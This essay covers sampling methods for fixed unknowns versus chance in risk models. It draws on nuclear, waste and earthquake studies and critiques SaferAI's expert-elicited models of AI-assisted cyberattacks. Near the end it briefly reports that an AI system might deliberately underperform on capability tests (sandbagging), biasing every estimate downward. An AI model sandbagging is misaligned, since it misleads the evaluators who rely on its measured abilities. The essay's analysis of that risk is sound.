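The variance of the number of successes is 24.5. Uncertainty about the rate contributes 20.5, which is the variance of the expected number. Chance contributes 4.1, which is the average variance between years with the same rate (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Redrawing the rate for each attack reduces the total variance to 4.5, slightly more than the chance part because a little of the uncertainty about the rate remains as variation between attacks.

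### One inner run per draw

A modeller who only wants the forecast can set K to 1, so that the program draws a success rate, simulates one year with it, and then draws a new rate. The program draws each rate with the right probability, and each number of successes with the right probability given that rate. The share of runs with ten or more successes therefore settles at the probability of that outcome averaged over the rates, which is the 16% on the mean curve. The same holds for every other level of harm, so one inner run per outer draw is enough to give the correct predictive distribution.

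To correct a program that redraws a fixed unknown, a modeller only has to move the draw outside the loop over attacks. She needs the second loop only to report ignorance and chance separately, which is easy to miss because textbook descriptions of two-loop sampling usually have many inner runs.

If computing time is limited, extra inner runs make the forecast less accurate because they leave time for fewer draws of the success rate. With 10,000 simulated years and a new rate for each, the estimate of the average number of successes has a standard error of 0.05. With 100 rates and 100 years for each, the standard error is 0.45. The modeller can use all 10,000 years for her forecast in both cases, but in the second case she should not treat them as independent.

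Some questions do need many inner runs, or a formula that replaces them. For example, a regulator might want to know how likely it is that the true chance of ten or more successes is above 50%. The answer depends on the separate curves, and one simulated year per draw is not enough to estimate any of them.

*Calculating Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information in Cost-Effectiveness Models* (Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2007) also uses two nested loops, to work out how much a decision maker should pay to learn some of the unknowns. Each loop takes an average, and the two averages have to stay separate because the decision maker chooses the best action after learning those unknowns but before finding out how chance turns out.

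Suppose each successful attack costs $5 million and a $20 million safeguard would stop all 50 attacks. Expected harm without the safeguard is $25 million, so the government should buy it. A test that revealed the success rate would let the government skip the safeguard whenever the rate was below 8%, which would be worth $5.9 million on average. If the program simulated one year per draw and chose the cheaper option in each, it would estimate the test's value at $6.6 million. That estimate assumes the government could decide whether to buy the safeguard already knowing how many attacks would succeed that year, which no test of the AI system could reveal.

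### Noise from the inner loop

With M outer draws and K inner runs per draw, the program simulates M times K years. A thousand draws with 10,000 years each make ten million years, which is manageable for a simple model of attacks but not for a simulation that takes a minute to run each year. Reducing either number makes the results less precise. Fifty outer draws, the number in Dakota's sample input file, leave only two or three above the 95th percentile, and 100 inner years give a very poor estimate of how often a once-in-a-thousand-years disaster happens.

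Cutting K also overstates the modeller's ignorance. The average of K simulated years differs from the true expected harm by chance, so the averages for different draws would vary even if every draw had the same success rate. The variance of these averages is the variance from ignorance plus the chance variance divided by K.

Using only ten inner runs hardly matters in the example with 50 attacks, where it gives a variance of 20.9 instead of 20.5. But it matters a great deal for rare events. In the earlier example with a 20% chance that alignment is hard, the true standard deviation of the yearly hazard is 2 percentage points. If the modeller estimates the hazard from ten simulated years per draw, the standard deviation comes out at 3.7 points, and most of the variance that appears to reflect ignorance is sampling noise.

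In health economics, where a single run may simulate thousands of patients, O'Hagan, Stevenson and Madan (2007), in *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Level Simulation Models*, deal with the problem through the algebra of analysis of variance. They say their methods will typically reduce the amount of computing by a factor of at least 20. The basic correction follows from the way the noise enters:

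```
variance from ignorance = variance of the averages for the M draws
                          − (average variance within a draw) / K
```

Each draw needs at least two inner runs, since variance can't be estimated from a single year. For the yearly hazard with ten inner runs, subtracting the second term, 0.00095, from the first, about 0.00135, leaves the correct 0.0004. A small sample can give a negative estimate, which is a sign that the noise is too large for the effect of ignorance to be measured. The correction fixes the variance estimate but doesn't remove the noise from the individual exceedance curves.

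O'Hagan and colleagues also give formulae for the best sample sizes. If the results are roughly normally distributed and the total number of simulated years is fixed, the estimate of the variance from ignorance is most accurate when K is about 1 plus the ratio of chance variance to ignorance variance. For the 50 attacks, this gives 1.2, so two runs per draw are enough. For the yearly hazard, it gives about 25, but that is only a starting point because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the results are far from normally distributed.

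### Cheaper ways to get the same curves

The inner loop takes the least computation when a formula replaces the simulation. Once the program has drawn a success rate, the number of successes in 50 independent attacks follows the binomial distribution, which gives the whole exceedance curve exactly. The figures in the table above therefore require no simulated years. Many models of AI harm are simple enough for this, especially if they report only expected annual harm, which requires only multiplication. The formula does not work if events within the year affect each other, for example if defenders fix a weakness after the first successful attack.

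Latin hypercube sampling makes better use of the outer draws. It divides the distribution of each unknown into as many equally likely slices as there are draws, takes one value from every slice and shuffles the order. *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (Osman, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) lists it as an option for the outer loop in work with Dakota. With 50 ordinary draws, the chance that none falls in the top 5% of success rates is 8%. Latin hypercube sampling always puts two or three there. This guarantee covers each unknown separately, so the sample may still contain no draw that combines an unusually capable AI system with unusually weak defences.

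Other methods remove the nested loops. Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2025) write in *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation via Decoupled Multi-Probability* that double loops often take too much computation for large engineering systems. They give the fixed unknowns a temporary distribution, calculate the joint distribution of the unknowns and the result, and then divide by the temporary distribution to get the distribution of the result for each value of the unknowns. They test this on a vibrating structure in an earthquake and on a car part that absorbs the force of a crash.

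A modeller can do something similar with the 10,000 single-year runs from the example if she stored each run's success rate along with its harm. The runs with rates close to 28% give an approximate exceedance curve for that rate, and she can repeat this for any other rate without simulating another year. This works well for one unknown, but with ten unknowns, few runs will be close to any particular combination of values. Modellers have little need for anything more elaborate than two loops if their model of AI harm simulates a year in a fraction of a second.

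### Where the outer distribution comes from

In *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) object that two-loop sampling often requires assumptions that nobody can defend. If the modeller doesn't know the success rate, she probably doesn't know the right distribution for it either, and making the loops faster doesn't help her justify one. They recommend representing chance with probability and ignorance with intervals, which give only a lower and an upper limit.

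The choice of distribution can change the results a lot. Suppose the modeller replaces Beta(1,9) with equal chances of a 1% and a 19% success rate. The mean is the same and the variance is almost the same, but the probability of 20 or more successes falls by a factor of about 70, from 1.7% to 0.02%. Eight failed attempts would be some reason to prefer the beta distribution. Without data, the modeller would choose between the two answers largely by taste.

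When people have only an upper and a lower limit for a number, they commonly treat every value in between as equally likely. *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) includes a small survey of how risk analysts handle this. Ferson asked an email list about the product of two numbers, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied said only that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method, and most of these described a simulation with uniform distributions. Such a simulation makes values in the middle much more likely than the extremes, which nothing in the question justifies.

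Ferson also shows how this can hide a risk. He multiplies a number known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.3 by a random quantity with a median of 5. If the first number has a uniform distribution, the product is below 1 about 15% of the time. But if the number is really 0.2, the product is below 1 half the time.

When some inputs are intervals and others vary by chance, the result is a probability box, or p-box, a pair of curves that bound the true exceedance curve. *Constructing probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) describes ways to build a p-box from data or theory and to combine p-boxes from sources that disagree. Dakota users can also treat the outer-loop unknowns as intervals instead of giving them probabilities.

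In the example with 50 attacks, the modeller might be willing to say only that the success rate is between 0.5% and 30%. The expected number of successes is then between 0.25 and 15, and the probability of ten or more is between practically zero and 96%. These ranges reflect what she knows, but they are too wide for most people to base a decision on.

### What intervals require of the modeller and the decision maker

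Intervals avoid one form of the redrawing error. If higher success rates always mean more harm, the worst case has every attack at the top of the interval, so it doesn't matter whether the attacks share a rate. The error returns when a higher value of an unknown helps the attacker at one step and hurts at another. In the earlier example, the chances of breaking in and of escaping detection were p and 1 − p, so the chance of getting through both steps is at most 25%. A program that treats the two steps as separate intervals would give an upper limit of 100%, because it would let p be 1 at the first step and 0 at the second.

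Finding the limits of a p-box is also a different task from sampling. Faes, Sofi and Valdebenito (2025), in *Avoiding two common pitfalls in uncertainty propagation*, complain that many researchers draw random values from an interval and report the highest and lowest results, which understates the worst case. In a test with three unknowns, random draws gave an error of about 10% after as much computing as an optimisation program needed to find the limits. The problem gets worse with more unknowns. With 20, a random draw has a one in 10²⁰ chance of putting them all in the worst tenth of their intervals. When harm rises or falls steadily with each unknown, the modeller can calculate the two extremes without a search.

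This caution makes the answer less useful to the decision maker. With a success rate between 0.5% and 30%, the $20 million safeguard would prevent an expected loss of between $1.25 million and $75 million. A government that always prepares for the worst should buy the safeguard, and should still buy it if it cost $70 million. Another government might reasonably refuse to pay $20 million, and the p-box gives no reason to prefer either government's choice.

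Chojnacki, Baccou and Destercke (2007), in *Numerical sensitivity and efficiency in the treatment of epistemic and aleatory uncertainty*, describe ignorance with nested intervals, each with its own level of confidence. They ask the decision maker to specify how cautious to be about these intervals before the analysis starts, which also reduces the computing needed. In their example, a full analysis takes 2,100 calculations, but finding an average over all the confidence levels takes only 100, and finding the most optimistic and most pessimistic results takes 200.

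Ferson acknowledges that people who treat probability as degree of belief would average over the modeller's beliefs about the success rate, however vague. He replies that an analyst's personal beliefs have no place in a public health regulation. But a government that refuses to put any probabilities on the success rate still has to decide about the safeguard, and choosing how cautious to be is also a judgement. Wherever the modeller can defend even a rough distribution, two-loop sampling seems more useful, provided she also shows how the answer changes under other plausible distributions.

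Chowdhary and Dupuis propose a compromise between a single distribution and limits alone. The modeller starts with a best-guess distribution and calculates the worst result over all distributions within a certain distance of it. The distance is measured by relative entropy, a standard gauge of how much one distribution differs from another. Under Beta(1,9), there is a 13% chance that the success rate is above 20%, but that chance can be as high as 31% if the modeller allows any distribution with a relative entropy of up to 0.1. For regulation, Chowdhary and Dupuis suggest that the interested parties negotiate the best guess and the permitted distance before anyone collects data, so that they can weigh the cost of checking a model against the protection of the public.

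## What nuclear, waste and earthquake studies learned

Nuclear engineers had to deal with uncertain failure rates long before anyone modelled AI misuse. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 included curves of how often accidents of different sizes would happen. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, write that one review committee's main criticism concerned the uncertainty of these curves. They thought the critics had a point, even though asking how confident analysts are in a risk curve seems to make no sense if the curve already expresses their confidence.

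### A probability for each frequency

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, and it is a definite number even if the trials are imaginary. The frequency of turbine failures at a particular plant, for example, is the average number per year if the plant ran for millions of years. A probability is a degree of belief. An engineer who doesn't know the frequency can spread her belief over its possible values, which Kaplan and Garrick call "probability of frequency". That distribution represents her ignorance of a fixed number.

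They explain the idea with a coin. The probability of heads on the next toss is a single number, but a forecast of the share of heads in 10,000 tosses is a curve over all the possible shares. Averaging over the curve gives the probability for the next toss, but nobody can work back from that probability to the curve. A program that redraws a fixed unknown for every event keeps only the probability for the next toss.

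Kaplan and Garrick also reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent small accident as equal. They want a whole curve instead, and they show how uncertain the frequencies are with a family of curves like the one two-loop sampling produces.

An analyst builds the family by adding up the uncertain frequencies of many accident scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick call this "a mechanical detail" and put it in an appendix, with one formula for independent frequencies and another for dependent ones. If several scenarios depend on the same failure rate, using the formula for independent frequencies is the same mistake as redrawing that rate for each scenario.

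A range for a long-run frequency can be mistaken for a prediction of the observed rate, which can fall outside the range by chance. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, cites an early study of the space shuttle whose analysts were 90% confident that the chance of losing the vehicle was between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76 per flight. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or 1 in 57, which is outside the range. But 113 flights are too few to measure the long-run frequency precisely. At 1 in 76, the chance of two or more losses in 113 flights is 44%, and even at 1 in 230 it is 9%. Older studies had put the chance of a loss as low as 1 in 100,000 per flight, which would make the chance of two or more losses less than one in a million.

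### Two valves with one failure rate

Reactor designers use redundant parts, so many serious accidents happen only if two or more similar parts fail together. Suppose a pipe has two valves of the same type in series, and water escapes only if both fail. An engineer's best guess is that a valve fails once in 1,000 demands. She represents her uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure probability follows a bell curve, and sets the median at her best guess and the 95th percentile at 1 in 100.

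Here, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm:

```
σ = ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40

separate draws:  mean joint failure = median² × exp(σ²)
one draw:        mean joint failure = median² × exp(2σ²)
ratio:           exp(σ²) = 7.1
```

Two valves both fail about once in 140,000 demands if the model makes a separate draw for each, but about once in 20,000 if it makes one draw for the pair. Separate draws give too low an answer, as the inequality for barriers showed, and the size of the error depends on the width of the distribution. With three valves, separate draws make joint failure look about 360 times too rare.

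An analyst who used the median for each valve would do even worse, estimating one joint failure in a million demands, which is 50 times too low. If she used means instead but still treated the valves as independent, her estimate would be about 7 times too low, which on a logarithmic scale is half the error she made with medians.

Most of the joint failures come from a few very high values of the failure rate. Draws above the 95th percentile account for 88% of the mean, and draws above the 99th percentile account for 68%. The factor of 7 is therefore only as reliable as the engineer's judgement about the far tail, where she probably has the least data. A program also needs many draws to estimate the mean. With 10,000 ordinary draws of the shared rate, the standard error is half of the true answer, and reducing it to a tenth of the true answer takes about 250,000 draws. The formula avoids this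 problem for two valves, but an analyst with a larger model has to check that the mean has stopped changing much as draws are added.

Guidance from about 2008 by EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, recommends drawing one failure rate for a type of pump in each Monte Carlo trial and using it for every pump failure that relies on the same data. This is the same correction as for a model of cyberattacks. Nuclear analysts call the dependence between the pumps' failure rates "state-of-knowledge correlation" because it comes from what they know about the pumps, which may have no physical connection.

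### Whether the parts really share a rate

Wilson and Hunt (2000) disagree with this treatment. They argue that risk analysts misunderstand what counts as correlated data, and that the standard theory gives overly conservative answers even when analysts apply it as intended. They consider it more realistic to treat the data as uncorrelated.

Their objection has some merit when a distribution describes real differences between parts. Suppose the engineer's records cover valves from many factories, some well made and some badly made. If she buys each of two valves from a factory picked at random, their failure rates differ and the program should draw twice. If she buys both from the same factory, their rates are probably similar and separate draws would be wrong. Knowing that both rates come from one distribution is therefore not enough to decide whether to draw once or twice.

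In many cases, the uncertainty comes partly from shared ignorance and partly from real differences between components. If each accounts for half of the variance of the logarithm of the valves' failure rate, the correct joint failure rate is 2.7 times what separate draws give, compared with 7.1 times if all of the variance comes from shared ignorance. Wilson and Hunt's recommendation would still understate the risk in the half-and-half case.

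Kaplan and Garrick describe a way to estimate such differences from data. An analyst first uses the records of many plants to estimate how much the frequency of an event varies between them. She starts with that variation for one plant, then updates it with the plant's own record to get a distribution for the frequency there. The update uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. A simulation of the plant over many years should draw the frequency from this distribution once per run, even though much of the original spread came from real differences between plants.

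State-of-knowledge correlation is also different from physical dependence. Suppose 5% of a valve's failures come from causes that disable both valves, such as a maintenance mistake. The average joint failure rate then rises to about 1 in 7,200 if the overall failure rate is drawn separately for each valve, and to 1 in 5,600 if it is drawn once for both. Separate draws now understate the correct rate by less than a quarter, because shared causes produce most of the joint failures in either case.

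### What regulators and standards ask for

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a 1984 draft that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released for public comment, warns against taking point estimates (single numbers) as given. According to EPRI, the NRC used risk assessment more after it published NUREG-1150, a study of the risk of severe accidents at five US nuclear plants, in the early 1990s.

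The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (NUREG-1855, 2009, revised 2017) gives detailed advice on shared failure rates. In the revision, the NRC warns that ignoring state-of-knowledge correlation leads analysts to underestimate both the mean risk and the uncertainty around it. Ignoring it can also make programs leave out failures that matter, because they save computing time by discarding combinations that seem too rare. With a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, a program that treated the two valves as independent would discard their joint failure, although they fail together about once in 20,000 demands.

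The main US standard for reactor risk assessment, from the engineering societies ASME and ANS, has three levels of detail called capability categories. As EPRI reported it in about 2008, the standard requires category II analysts to account for the correlation in the mean frequency of core damage "when significant". Category III analysts must carry the full distributions through the model and include the correlation. The NRC's guidance requires analysts in every category to check whether the correlation matters in the most important accident sequences. If it does, even category I analysts must meet the stricter category II requirements.

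Getting the mean right matters in practice because NRC staff compare mean values with their limits when a plant's owner asks for a change. An analyst can skip the full calculation by showing that most of the risk comes from accidents in which no two failures depend on the same parameter. According to NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, the agency's regulatory guide on the quality of risk assessments has mainly supported voluntary applications from operating plants, such as requests for licence amendments. These requirements therefore don't apply to every safety calculation at a reactor.

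EPRI also worked out how large a share of the total risk can involve parts with a shared rate before the error in the mean reaches 10%. The columns for two and three parts below come from the lognormal formula, and the last two are EPRI's approximate limits:

| 95th percentile divided by median | True joint failure rate relative to separate draws, two parts | Same, three parts | EPRI limit on share of risk, two parts | EPRI limit, three parts |
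|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 3.8 times | 18% | 3% |
| 5 | 2.6 times | 18 times | 8% | 1% |
| 10 | 7.1 times | about 360 times | 2% | much less than 1% |

In the reactor models that EPRI surveyed, accounting for the correlation usually raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%. Plants often have separate data for valves in different systems, so fewer parts share the same unknown rate. The models already include physical causes that disable several parts at once, and these tend to add more risk than the correction does.

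The average hides some large errors, however. EPRI highlights that the correlation can matter a great deal in accidents where several valves rupture together and let coolant escape into connected piping. It can also matter more for a decision about a small change to a plant than for the plant's total, because the change may mostly affect accidents that involve similar parts.

### Why reactor studies seldom need a second loop

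Reactor analysts usually use only one loop. In each trial, the program draws the unknown failure rates and calculates the frequency of core damage by multiplying and adding the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. This formula gives the expected frequency for each set of rates, so the program doesn't simulate individual years. The trials together give a distribution for the frequency, and EPRI recommends reporting its 5th and 95th percentiles as well as its mean.

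The result is enough for a regulator to compare the frequency of core damage with a limit. It does not give the distribution of harm in a particular year, which also depends on how much radioactive material escapes, where the wind blows and how many people live there.

Explicit nesting is more common in studies of accident consequences and in assessments of waste repositories, such as the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. In an invented example, a repository has to contain its waste for thousands of years. Nobody knows how easily water moves through the surrounding rock, but the rock's properties stay the same throughout a run. Whether and when somebody accidentally drills into the repository is a matter of chance. A late intrusion may release less radioactivity than an early one because some of the waste has decayed, while a second intrusion may be worse than the first because water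 can enter through one hole and leave through the other. Simulating so many possible histories is often easier than finding a formula. An outer loop draws the properties of the rock, and an inner loop simulates intrusions for each draw. A program with two loops can still give a wrong answer if it redraws the rock's properties in the inner one.

### Earthquakes at one site

Earthquake engineers face a similar choice when they use records from many places to estimate shaking at one building. The records vary partly because earthquakes differ and partly because the places do. Soft ground, for example, may amplify the shaking in every earthquake. If an engineer treats all this variation as chance in each earthquake, her simulation in effect redraws the building's ground conditions every time. Seismologists call this the ergodic assumption. It treats differences between places as differences between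 earthquakes at one place.

Suppose an area has a strong earthquake every ten years on average, and typical shaking is a quarter of what would damage a building. Across all records, the logarithm of the shaking has a standard deviation of 0.7. Differences between sites and the paths waves take to reach them contribute a standard deviation of 0.4, and differences between earthquakes account for the rest. For simplicity, all earthquakes reach a given site by the same path.

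| Site and path | Average time between damaging earthquakes |
|---|---|
| Redrawn for every earthquake | 420 years |
| Shaking one standard deviation above average | 230 years |
| Average shaking | 1,260 years |
| Shaking one standard deviation below average | more than 10,000 years |

Replacing the ergodic assumption with measurements from the site would cut the estimated hazard to a third for the average site but almost double it for a site that amplifies shaking by one standard deviation. Without measurements, the engineer gets the same average frequency over all possible sites as with redrawing, but she should present 420 years as an average over very different possibilities. She could learn much more about the building's future from a few years of recordings at the site, whereas redrawing implies that such recordings have no special relevance.

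Earthquakes can also make similar parts fail together, since two identical pumps in the same room undergo almost the same shaking. The NRC notes that a seismic study's conclusions can change depending on whether the parts' strength and response are treated as independent, and that experts have not agreed on how to improve the usual method. Drawing a shared unknown only once would not settle how to treat this dependence, because it is physical.

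### What carries over to AI

AI risk models can make an assumption much like the ergodic one. A modeller might fit a distribution to the success rates of many AI systems and draw a new rate from it for every attack, even though all the criminals in the simulation use the same system. This is the same mistake as redrawing the ground conditions under a building for every earthquake.

The two-valve calculation also applies directly to an attack with several steps that depend on the same ability. EPRI's finding that the error is usually below 10% does not carry over, because reactor models contain many combinations of failures, and most of the risk often comes from combinations with no shared failure rate. In a model of AI misuse, every step of every attack may depend on the same system.

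Reactor studies are also less sensitive to redrawing from one year to the next, because core damage is rare. Apostolakis reports that the Reactor Safety Study put the frequency of core damage at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 reactor-years. For a reactor with an average frequency of one in 10,000 and the same wide lognormal distribution as the valves, the chance of core damage over 40 years is about 0.4% whether the program draws the frequency once or every year. The two answers differ by only about 1% of that figure. If 100 such reactors share the same unknown frequency, the chance of core damage in at least one of them over the same period is 23% with one draw and 33% with redrawing for every reactor and year. Criminals who make thousands of attempts with one AI system are more like the 100 reactors than the single one, and their attempts succeed far more often than reactors suffer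 core damage.

Nuclear engineers have also studied unknowns that are more like whether an AI system can carry out a step at all. *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties* (Kaplan, 1993) builds on research into whether the steel liner of a reactor's containment would fail after the core had melted. If the physics meant that molten fuel would either always or never break through the liner under given conditions, a 10% probability of failure would describe uncertainty about which was true. Simulating ten meltdowns under those conditions and letting the liner fail in about one would be the same mistake as redrawing an AI system's capability for every attack.

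Modellers of AI harm have much less data than reactor engineers, who can use years of records on how often pumps and valves fail. The NRC expects greater uncertainty for new reactor designs because some of their parts have no operating history. It suggests using data from existing plants or from similar equipment in other industries, and adjusting for differences such as higher temperatures by expert judgement. A modeller can likewise start from an older AI system's record, but must judge how much of it applies to the new one. Records of successful attacks are harder to interpret than records of broken valves, because criminals choose their targets and change their methods when defenders respond.

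Software is a more basic difficulty. Apostolakis lists digital software failures among the things that reactor risk assessments handle badly or not at all. He praises analysts for not rushing to adopt models that treat software as a black box and give it a failure rate "based on dubious assumptions". At the time, researchers were trying to understand how software might fail before they put numbers on it, and plant designers relied on extensive testing and on using several different programs. A model of AI harm often has to assign a probability to the behaviour of one very complicated piece of software, which is close to what he praised analysts for avoiding. He also says that the assessments leave out the influence of safety culture, and that crews sometimes control an accident in unusual ways that no model anticipated. AI developers' decisions during a crisis would be at least as hard to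 model.

Reactors have a known set of parts, which makes it easier to list what could go wrong, but engineers still miss things. Apostolakis describes a study of the space shuttle's auxiliary power units. An older method had identified 313 scenarios and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. The study found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those 20 were not on the list.

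Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of. They propose to estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, as for any other category, using the evidence that no such scenario has happened yet, since analysts would otherwise have listed it. This works better for reactors than for AI. Suppose an analyst first considers every yearly probability between 0 and 100% equally likely, and then sees no unexpected accident in 1,000 reactor-years. She should put the chance of one in the next reactor-year at about 0.1%. After five years without such an accident from a new kind of AI system, the same calculation gives 14%. That figure mostly reflects the arbitrary starting assumption, and even counting five years of evidence may be too many if developers replace their systems every few months.

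AI modellers could easily adopt some of the nuclear industry's practices. Apostolakis thinks independent experts should review a risk assessment before anyone uses it to make a decision, and that the assessment should not be the only basis for that decision. EPRI asks analysts to calculate the mean with shared failure rates and record how far it differs from the result of running the model on the average of each input. An AI modeller could publish the same comparison and list the inputs that the program draws only once, so that readers can see what the attacks in a run have in common without searching the code.

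## How published models of AI misuse draw their inputs

SaferAI, a research organisation, describes in words how its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks draw their inputs. Other modellers publish a formula and leave more of this unspecified. In both cases, it is useful to ask which inputs have one value that applies to every attack, how often the program draws each of them, what the spread of the results represents, and what would change if the program drew the inputs differently.

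### Nine types of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues built nine models for SaferAI, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails, to gangs that encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom, to the most capable states, which spy on other governments.

Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step of the attack, since an attack fails if any step fails. Murray and colleagues take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use.

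To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked experts to suppose that a certain benchmark task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, and then to estimate each factor in the model. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies paid people to find. Nine human experts did this for one model, in which gangs attack small firms with ransomware. That model has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to answer as five different experts. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

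All four factors are fixed unknowns, because the experts were estimating averages. The simulated experts were told to give a 90% interval that reflects confidence in the estimate and excludes variation within the population.

### One value per run

The program has a single loop. On each pass, it picks one expert at random and draws one value for every factor from the distributions fitted to that expert's answers. It then multiplies the values to get the expected annual damage, without simulating individual attacks. Murray and colleagues write in their methodology paper that "all randomness reflects epistemic uncertainty about parameters." Reactor analysts calculate the frequency of core damage the same way.

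SaferAI's models therefore do not redraw the success rate for every attack. Doing so would have made the spread of their results much narrower. Suppose 200 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, and an expert puts their success rate at 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With one draw per run, the expected number of successes has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 500. If a program simulated all 10,000 attempts and redrew the rate for each, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of only 30.

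Murray and colleagues say that two-loop sampling would be an applicable extension, but they left it out to keep the first version simple and easy to interpret. They also write that Monte Carlo simulation captures "the large natural variation of risk outcomes". That would be chance variation, which their program does not simulate.

### What the spread says about a single year

SaferAI's results describe expected annual damage, not the damage of a particular year, and the difference matters most for rare attacks. Suppose a modeller is sure that five states each make one attempt a year to disable a power grid, that each attempt has a 4% chance of success, and that a success causes $10 billion in damage. Expected annual damage is $2 billion in every run, so she can be certain that it exceeds $1 billion. But 82% of years have no successful attack, so the chance that damage exceeds $1 billion in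 the coming year is only 18%.

A program like SaferAI's would output 100% for this case. A reader who took that as the chance of more than $1 billion in damage next year, as the methodology paper's abstract suggests, would overestimate the chance by a factor of more than five.

For common attacks, the two answers can be close. With 1,000 expected successes, the actual number varies by only about 3% from year to year if the success rate stays the same. The damage may vary much more, because a few attacks with very large losses can account for much of the total. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these extremes separately.

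The program could easily forecast the chance of at least one successful attack in the coming year. Each run already has a number of attempts and a chance of success, which are enough to calculate this probability for that run, and the average over all runs would be the forecast. Calculating this probability is one of the stated aims of the final step in the methodology paper, although the published results focus on expected damage.

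To produce a full exceedance curve, the program would need a second loop and would also have to draw the damage of each attack from a distribution. The experts estimated only the average damage, not how much it varies between attacks, so SaferAI would have to ask them new questions or fit a distribution to past losses, which victims often keep secret. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds some amount to an expected level of harm.

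### Doubts that affect several steps

Since the program takes all the values in a run from the same expert, it preserves disagreement between experts. Suppose an attack has six steps. One expert thinks each step has a 40% chance of success, and another thinks 80%. The program picks one of them for each run, so the average chance of completing the attack is 13%. If it picked an expert separately for each step, the average would be 5%.

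The program does not preserve an individual expert's doubts in the same way. One expert might be torn between 40% and 80%, and think that whichever is right holds for all six steps. Her beliefs would match those of the two experts combined, but the program would give an answer of 5% because it draws each step from her range separately.

Experts' estimates for several steps could easily share an error, because none of the experts knows how well an AI system that solves hacking puzzles would do against a real company's defences. If the puzzles are a poor guide, those estimates will all be too high. Some of the uncertainty applies only to single steps. In the discussion of ransomware, many of the human experts found it hard to judge from a hacking benchmark whether AI would help with extracting the ransom. Someone also argued that newer training methods produce systems that are very strong in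 technical subjects but not much better at writing. If so, an AI system could be excellent at breaking in but mediocre at negotiating.

Three of SaferAI's own estimates give an idea of the size of the error. They come from a test in which Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer some falsified numbers to see whether he would object, which he did. The original numbers describe a ransomware attack without AI. The chance of running malicious code on the victim's computers is most likely 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%. For gaining administrator rights it is 70%, with a range from 25% to 90%, and for collecting confidential files it is 90%, with a range from 75% to 95%. Beta distributions fitted to the ends of these ranges give approximately the following results:

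| | Separate draw for each step | One unknown behind all three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of completing all three | 30% | 35% |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 7% to 58% | 4% to 77% |

The shared unknown here could be the quality of small firms' defences. Some of the uncertainty is specific to each step, so the right answer lies between the columns. Drawing separately for each step lowers the average by at most a seventh, which is minor compared with the other uncertainties, but it makes the range considerably too narrow. It would lower the average more if there were more steps or lower chances of success.

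The average may still be right, because the experts estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the attackers succeeded at the previous one. An expert who is torn between 40% and 80% for both steps should say 60% for the first. A success there makes 80% twice as likely as 40%, so she should raise her estimate for the second step to 67%. The product is then 40%, the correct chance of passing both steps. But this depends on her revising her view of the AI system at every step, and a question about the average success rate of a group of attackers does not obviously prompt her to do so. Even if she does, the spread will still be wrong, because the program draws her remaining uncertainty about each step separately.

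Murray and colleagues also point out that all the steps depend on the benchmark score, which explains some of the correlation between them. This accounts for correlation that comes from what the score shows about an AI system, but not for correlation that comes from errors in the score. According to the methodology paper, a serious error can arise if testers fail to bring out everything a system can do, or if the system deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect that if they added this possibility, it would matter more than any other parameter, because it would lead to underestimates in all the models at once. The current results leave out this shared unknown.

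Separate draws can also overstate the chance of success. Some steps offer attackers a choice of routes, such as deceiving an employee or exploiting a flaw in the company's software, and only one needs to work. If each route's chance of success is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, separate draws give a 75% chance that at least one of two routes works. If both routes depend on the same unknown, the correct figure is 66%. In a model with both kinds of step, the errors partly cancel, and it is hard to tell in advance which is larger.

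The number of attackers also depends on the chance of success, because more criminals will probably try a method that works well. Murray and colleagues say they do not measure this relationship. Suppose there are either 100 or 300 gangs, each making one attempt, and the success rate is either 5% or 15%. Drawing the two separately gives an average of 20 successes. If the higher success rate always comes with the larger number of gangs, the average is 25. The models capture some of this dependence when one expert gives high values for both factors, but not when a single expert is unsure about both.

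### What a benchmark score stands for

In their published results, Murray and colleagues set each benchmark to a single task, so they do not have to choose between modeling uncertainty about one AI system and modeling a mixture of systems. One setting represents the best AI systems of October 2025, and another represents a system that can reliably solve every task.

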